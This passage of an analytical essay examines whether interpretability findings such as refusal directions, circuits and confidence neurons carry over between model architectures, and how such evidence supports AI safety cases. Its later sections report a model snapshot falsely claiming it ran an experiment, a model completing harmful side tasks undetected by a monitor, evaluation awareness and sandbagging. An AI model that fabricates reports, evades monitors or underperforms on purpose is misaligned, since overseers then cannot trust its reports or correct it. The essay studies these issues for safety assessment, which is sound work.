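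Phi-3-mini failed for a different reason. In a second test, which measured how much the model's refusals depend on the carried direction, task prompts lowered recovery from 21–69% to 4–13%. Phi-3-mini's own direction also failed when the researchers computed it from vectors rescaled to length 1, but it worked when they used the raw vectors. Rescaling can considerably change the direction of an average. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost along the first coordinate, but after rescaling both to length 1 the average is (0.5, 0.5). The poor result therefore came from how the researchers prepared the vectors, and is little evidence of whether Phi-3-mini represents refusal differently.

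### Refusal in models without attention

State-space models carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B with two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used only a rotation to map between models, because a more flexible map might construct the target's refusal direction instead of finding a shared one.

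A rotation is a stricter test, but not as strict as they suggest, because it can turn any single direction into any other. It preserves the angles between directions, though, so evidence that several related distinctions carry over together is more convincing. Bosco and Srinivasan provide some. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) to detect harmful requests in a transformer, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba, and tested it on eight kinds of request, holding out one kind at a time. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance.

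The rotated probe averaged 0.95, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. On the hardest kind, both scores dropped to 0.75 and 0.78. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the rotated probe scored 0.33. The rotated refusal direction also affected refusals in Falcon-Mamba far more than a random direction did. The evidence was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model where random directions also had a sizeable effect, and in the attention blocks of Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space blocks.

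Bosco and Srinivasan had to read the direction from a different place in Falcon-Mamba than in the transformers. In the transformers, they obtained a usable direction from the attention block's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Falcon-Mamba has no attention block, so they used the output of its state-space block. Directions estimated from the residual stream after the block's output was added mostly produced incoherent text.

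This last result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that directions estimated from the summed stream worked in ten transformers, including Llama 3.1 8B. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that stream directions can work within a narrow range of strengths. The two studies also used different prompts and measured different effects. Reading the block output may be safer, but it isn't always necessary in transformers.

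A model may refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because the request is unsafe. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy.

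Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along their common direction. These figures overstate the overlap, because the common direction is halfway between the two, and even perpendicular directions would score 0.71. A map that carries over refusal in general may therefore miss the part specific to safety, and counting refusal phrases in the target model's answers wouldn't reveal this.

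### Shared content in different layers

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested whether two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, devote similar resources to the same programming concepts. The study covered 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam found the MLP outputs whose absolute value exceeded 0.5 on every prompt that used the construct, then measured the share of these outputs that did not also respond when the keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment.

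Largely the same concepts had the most specific circuitry in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept-specific share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six simple Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, Qwen had many active outputs by layer 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

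The fixed threshold of 0.5 makes the results on location and build-up less certain. Doubling everything that the embedding and blocks of a pre-norm RMSNorm model write to the residual stream would leave its predictions unchanged, but more MLP outputs would pass the threshold. Some of the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek could therefore come from scale. A threshold relative to each layer's typical values would reduce this problem. Probes in Qwen could tell the concepts from their keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer, so the model represents the concepts outside the peak too.

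Wilam ran intervention tests on the circuits only in Qwen, using Python code. Removing the concept-specific neurons had a clear selective effect for four concepts and a marginal one for two, while `break` failed the test. Wilam states that the design can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and initialization.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Before attributing a difference between two models' circuits to architecture, a researcher needs to know how much circuits vary within a single model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) measured this in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The circuit was the set of connections between components left after an automated search removed those that hardly affected the output.

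The researchers repeated the search three times, with newly sampled tokens, for each of four ranges of token frequency and a mixed control. The table shows the average overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of connections in at least one of them.

| Pythia model | Same frequency range | Different ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
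| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Two circuits with 1,000 connections each and an overlap of 0.39 share only about 560 connections, even though they come from the same model and the same task. Changing the frequency range barely lowers the overlap further.

The circuits nevertheless did the same job. Connections selected for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The tests can also detect real differences. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

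Repeated circuit searches agree more on large components, such as attention heads, than on small ones, such as neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in two protein models with five random seeds. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five circuits, but only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons did. In ESM-C, the counts were 102 of 124 heads and 3,510 of 19,233 neurons.

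Retraining the same model with a new seed adds more variation. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies each of many small language models and five copies of each GPT-2 small configuration. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. They also report that the residual stream was more stable, but they measured it on a different scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. If the residual stream is more stable, that would help explain why a direction in it can carry over between models whose heads differ.

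### Changing one choice at a time

The comparisons between released models can't show that normalization or tying caused a transfer to fail, because the models differ in too many other ways. A successful transfer is easier to interpret, because if a mechanism appears in models with different norms, those differences don't prevent it, whatever else varies.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes layers that partly reverse the latest update to the residual stream. One possible cause is that pre-norm removes the length of the stream vector from each block's input. But the correction also appears in OLMo 2, which uses output norm, and in Gemma 2, which uses sandwich norm. It therefore doesn't require ordinary pre-norm, although its strength might still depend on the norm.

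When two models are compared by their sparse autoencoder features, differences can come from the autoencoders as well as the models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and trained one with 12,288 for Mamba-130M. The paper acknowledges the mismatch but argues that the patterns in Mamba are distinctive enough to reflect its architecture. Training autoencoders of the same size in the same way for both models would test this directly.

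A few experiments change one design choice and check whether the model learns a different mechanism. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers and changed only the MLP block. With an ordinary MLP, deleting the block after training left 12% of the output digits correct. With a mixture-of-experts block of the same total size, 44% stayed correct, because attention had learned more of the task. With the router frozen at random values, 49% stayed correct, so the shift didn't depend on learned routing. With a single MLP as narrow as one expert, 24% stayed correct, so the smaller MLP per token explains part of the shift.

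Smithline and Mascioli also found that gated MLPs, which Llama and Qwen use, can hide an algorithm from methods that examine one neuron at a time. On modular addition, the strongest frequency accounted for an average of 34% of a neuron's variation in ordinary MLPs and 17% in gated ones, although results varied widely between seeds. Both designs solved the task, and combinations of neurons in the gated model still showed the periodic structure. The main experiments used no normalization, so the effects could be larger or smaller in models that use it.

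Bali and colleagues ran the closest experiment on limiting weight size. They replaced Adam with AdamW, a version with a separate weight-decay step. Heads became more similar across seeds in the deeper models, while perplexity hardly changed. Attention sinks could account for some of the increase in similarity. Sun and colleagues found more sinks with weight decay than without it, and two heads that both attend mostly to the first token look alike even if they otherwise differ. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how much of the increase remains.

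*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares circuits in dense models with circuits in models of the same depth that have 75% sparse weights. Both kinds of model use RMSNorm, so the comparison can isolate the effect of sparsity but not of the norm. Sun and colleagues changed only the norm in a 7-billion-parameter model, but they measured spikes and sinks, not the circuit for a task. Nobody appears to have changed only the norm or only the tying in a language model and then compared task circuits or sparse autoencoder features. Armstrong and colleagues list both the norm and tying as untested in their own work.

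To test the effect of tying embeddings, researchers could train five tied and five untied copies of a small model on the same data, then extract the circuit for one task several times from each. If circuits from tied and untied copies differed no more than circuits from two tied copies, the researchers would have no sign that tying had changed the mechanism. If they differed more, the researchers would still have to intervene on matching components to check that the circuits work differently. They would also need an untied model with fewer parameters elsewhere, because untying adds a second matrix and the extra capacity could itself change the circuit.

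## Using evidence from one architecture in a safety claim about another

Refusal directions carried over between chat models that place their normalization layers differently. A developer with a new model might want to rely on that result instead of repeating the experiment. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the developer wants to claim about the new model.

Developers in safety-critical industries make safety claims in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Evidence from another system therefore supports the case only if the two systems are alike in the relevant respect, and the developer must argue that they are. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*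 (2026), safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on stable architectures, which modern AI doesn't have. The paper also lists "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven kinds for AI safety cases.

### Interpretability in system cards and risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with test results for each major release. It also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models. Much of the interpretability work in the system cards is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

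| Model | What Anthropic did inside the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | probed for evaluation awareness and inhibited it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | translated activations into text; inhibited evaluation awareness |
| Claude Mythos 5 | monitored activations; steered against awareness of being graded |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | translated activations into text for transcripts already flagged as concerning |
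| Claude Mythos 5.2 | scored audit transcripts for internal signs of evaluation awareness |

The Sonnet entry comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the Mythos 5 entry from its June 2026 card, and the Mythos 5.1 entry from its September 2026 *System Card*. For Opus 4.6, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the translations, and a blog review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card on inhibition. The Mythos 5.2 scores come from a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

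Anthropic ran these analyses on the models it was assessing, so it didn't have to transfer findings between architectures. But for Mythos 5.1, all the activations came from an early snapshot, a version saved during training. Anthropic concluded that the findings resembled those for earlier models and didn't indicate significant misalignment. Applying that conclusion to the released model assumes that later training didn't change the relevant mechanisms. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2.

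Evidence from older models plays a larger part in the risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and experience with earlier Anthropic models is one of the four supports for that claim. The report also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* also counted experience with earlier models as evidence. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 gives interpretability a modest role, as "exploratory" support for the claim that the model couldn't undermine its alignment assessment.

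### Representations, monitors and causes

The easiest claim to support is that a model represents something. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and the probes generalized across prompts. This is good evidence that Llama 3.3 represents the distinction. Claims of this kind are the most likely to hold in another model, but researchers still have to find the representation there.

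The translations in the system cards need more careful interpretation than a probe's output. Anthropic's tool, a natural language autoencoder, starts from two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

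In one example, the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 had no tools for running code but reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The interpretability tool described the activations at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The snapshot couldn't have run the experiment, so its report was false. This doesn't confirm that the snapshot represented the report as false, because the copy that writes the descriptions is itself a language model and may have inferred this from other information in the activation. For similar reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their Opus 4.6 case studies with independent methods.

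A claim that a monitor detects bad behaviour at a stated error rate requires a representation, a threshold, and test cases that resemble the inputs it will receive in use. A change of architecture can affect the threshold even when the representation carries over perfectly. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless text are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A monitor that flags scores above 2.33 will then flag about 1% of harmless texts. If a second model has the same representation but its residual stream vectors are twice as long, the scores have standard deviation 2, and the same threshold flags about 12%.

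The probe still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones just as often, so a transfer test that reports only ranking wouldn't reveal the problem. Bosco and Srinivasan's test of a rotated probe in Falcon-Mamba used a ranking score. A developer can reset the false-alarm rate using harmless text from the new model, but also needs harmful examples to measure how much the monitor misses.

The error rate of a monitor that reads text is also specific to the model it monitors. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it succeeded in 16 to 17% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning. Those attempts include ones where the model failed the side task, so the monitor's miss rate on completed tasks can be higher. If the model had completed half the side tasks, a 16% success rate would mean that the monitor missed 32% of the completed ones.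 Ordinary transcripts may also contain few of the hardest cases. Anthropic has built a separate benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, from evasive transcripts that exploit monitors' blind spots.

A monitor may work well by detecting only a by-product of the behaviour, so showing that a particular component causes the behaviour requires an intervention. When Anthropic inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts. This is causal evidence, but the quoted card gives two possible explanations for it. The model may behave better when it classifies its situation as a test, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse in any setting.

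The Mythos 5.2 scores are described in causal terms but don't come from an intervention. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the internal readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice. But a judge model assigns the scores by reviewing readouts, and cheema finds little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. The 43% is therefore better evidence that the model represents this awareness than that the awareness affects its behaviour. The comparison between models also assumes that the readouts are equally sensitive in all four.

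### Why absence is hardest to carry over

A single successful experiment can establish that a mechanism exists. A claim that no harmful mechanism is present has to cover every mechanism that could do harm, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of transcripts, and a search detects each case with probability $s$. If the search finds nothing in $n$ independent transcripts, the 95% upper limit on $r$ is about

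$$r\approx\frac{3}{sn}$$

If a search finds no cases in 1,000 transcripts, the upper limit on how often they occur is 0.3% if the search detects every case, and 3% if it detects only one in ten. If the fraction it detects, $s$, is unknown, the result gives no useful limit.

Researchers can estimate $s$ by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the search finds the misbehaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their tool beat baselines at investigating such a model. The estimate of $s$ may be too high for misbehaviour that arises naturally, which could be harder to find.

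Evidence from one architecture may not hold in another, where the same behaviour can come from a different mechanism. For example, a search for attention sinks that looks for activations in the thousands would work on Sun and colleagues' pre-norm model but find no sinks in their DynamicTanh model, which had more of them.

Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty, because a model that recognizes a test may misbehave less often in it than in deployment. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose case studies in which the model didn't mention being in an evaluation, but noted that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reading of the August risk report, similarly notes that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is inherently hard to detect.

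The August report supports its claim about unknown misalignment with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Together, these are stronger evidence than any one alone if they would fail for different reasons. But if the earlier models and the adversarial experiments both used the old architecture, switching to a new one could weaken both at once.

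Claims that a model lacks a capability are somewhat easier to test, because evaluators can ask it to do the task. Google DeepMind has made a safety case of this type about scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites an external review of it. Failure at a task is still weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if it might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

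### Testing a transfer step by step

Someone who wants to use a finding from one model in a claim about another can check it in four steps:

1. Name the property that the claim relies on, as something an experiment can measure.
2. Work out which design choices the property depends on, using algebra where possible.
3. Find an experiment that retrained a model with one of those choices changed, and check what happened to the property.
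4. Repeat the measurement on the target model, with a suitable control.

For example, suppose a company lets a model act without human approval whenever the model gives its answer a probability above 90%. The company argues that this is safe because confidence neurons in the last layer keep the model from becoming overconfident. Its evidence comes from the original GPT-2 Medium, but the company uses the version without LayerNorm. A search of the weights finds the same three confidence neurons in both versions.

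The search uses only the neurons' weights, but the company's argument relies on these neurons making the output less certain when they activate. The relevant measurement is therefore the change in the output's entropy when a researcher holds the neurons' activations at their average.

You can find the error just by asking which design choices this property depends on. Confidence neurons act through the final norm's divisor, which is constant in the model without LayerNorm, so they cannot act this way there.

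A company that didn't know about the constant divisor would have to rely on the ablation to find the error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ablating the three neurons no longer changed the entropy measurably. This experiment covers both the retraining step and the test on the target, though the retraining was only fine-tuning. The company would have missed the error if it had repeated the weight search on the target instead of the ablation, so it has to name the right property at the start.

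Comparing architectures doesn't always show whether a finding will hold in another model. GPT-2 XL has the same norms and tied embeddings as the smaller GPT-2 models, but its confidence neurons have a much weaker effect, in the opposite direction. The architecture doesn't predict this difference, so detecting it requires an ablation on GPT-2 XL itself.

Although the transfer failed, the model without LayerNorm may still regulate its confidence in another way. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which affect confidence by moving the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. These neurons act on the logits directly, so they don't need a variable divisor. In any case, the company would do better to measure how often the model is right when it gives an answer more than 90% probability. Knowing the mechanism could help the company choose difficult tests,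 such as repeated text, where the original GPT-2 uses its confidence neurons heavily.

### Small open models and tests on the deployed model

There is a good argument for studying small open models even if nobody deploys them. Researchers can intervene on any component and retrain the model several times with one design choice changed. Such retraining is rarely affordable for a frontier model. Work on open models also produces methods that can be applied to other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and already-trained autoencoders for popular open models, so outsiders can study how the autoencoders fail. A developer can apply the method to a new model, but has to train a new autoencoder because training starts from copies of that model.

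Others would count only tests on the deployed model as evidence about it. They can point to the reversal in GPT-2 XL, and to the definition of a safety case, which concerns a particular system in a particular setting. But they would still need the smaller models. A clean result on the deployed model is hard to interpret unless researchers know what the test can detect, and they usually learn that from models where they already know the answer.

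The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a good record should count when the direct test is weak. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction had some effect in every run with 32 task prompts, so it is reasonable to expect some transfer to another pre-norm chat model. But that record isn't enough to estimate a monitor's error rate or to rule out a second refusal mechanism in the new model. A decision with serious consequences should be based on the direct test, and a developer who can't run one should state the claim as a hypothesis.

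### What outsiders can check

Outsiders often can't carry out these steps. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic hasn't disclosed the architecture, parameter count or training methods of Mythos 5. Without knowing the architecture, an outsider can't tell which findings from open models should apply. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. It describes such practices as common across the industry.

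Evaluators with special access see more. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. This was enough for a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. To check a claim about a specific neuron, METR would also have needed access to activations or an employee willing to run the test. METR drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

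Text access is enough to test whether a model behaves as we'd expect if it had a claimed mechanism. If a developer claims that certain neurons prevent overconfidence, an outsider can ask the model questions with known answers and compare its confidence with its accuracy. Overconfidence would count against the claim, but its absence wouldn't show that the neurons were responsible.

If an API returned complete log-probabilities, an outsider could also find evidence of a final norm, because that norm confines the logits to a high-dimensional ellipse. For a model with 4,096 stream coordinates, a general ellipse of that dimension has about 8.4 million unknown parameters, so fitting it would take roughly that many outputs. The fit wouldn't show where the other norms are.

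Outsiders can also check whether the published evidence matches the claim, as cheema did for Mythos 5.2. They can look up which snapshot the activations came from, which control intervention supports a causal claim, and the detection rate of any search that found nothing.

A developer could let outsiders check more of this without publishing its architecture. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, METR saw the text that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. An evaluator could similarly learn in confidence which norms a model uses and whether its embeddings are tied. The evaluator could then develop an ablation test on an open model and set the passing score before the developer runs the test on the released weights. Running the same test on a copy of the developer's model with a planted mechanism would show whether the test can detect anything in that architecture.
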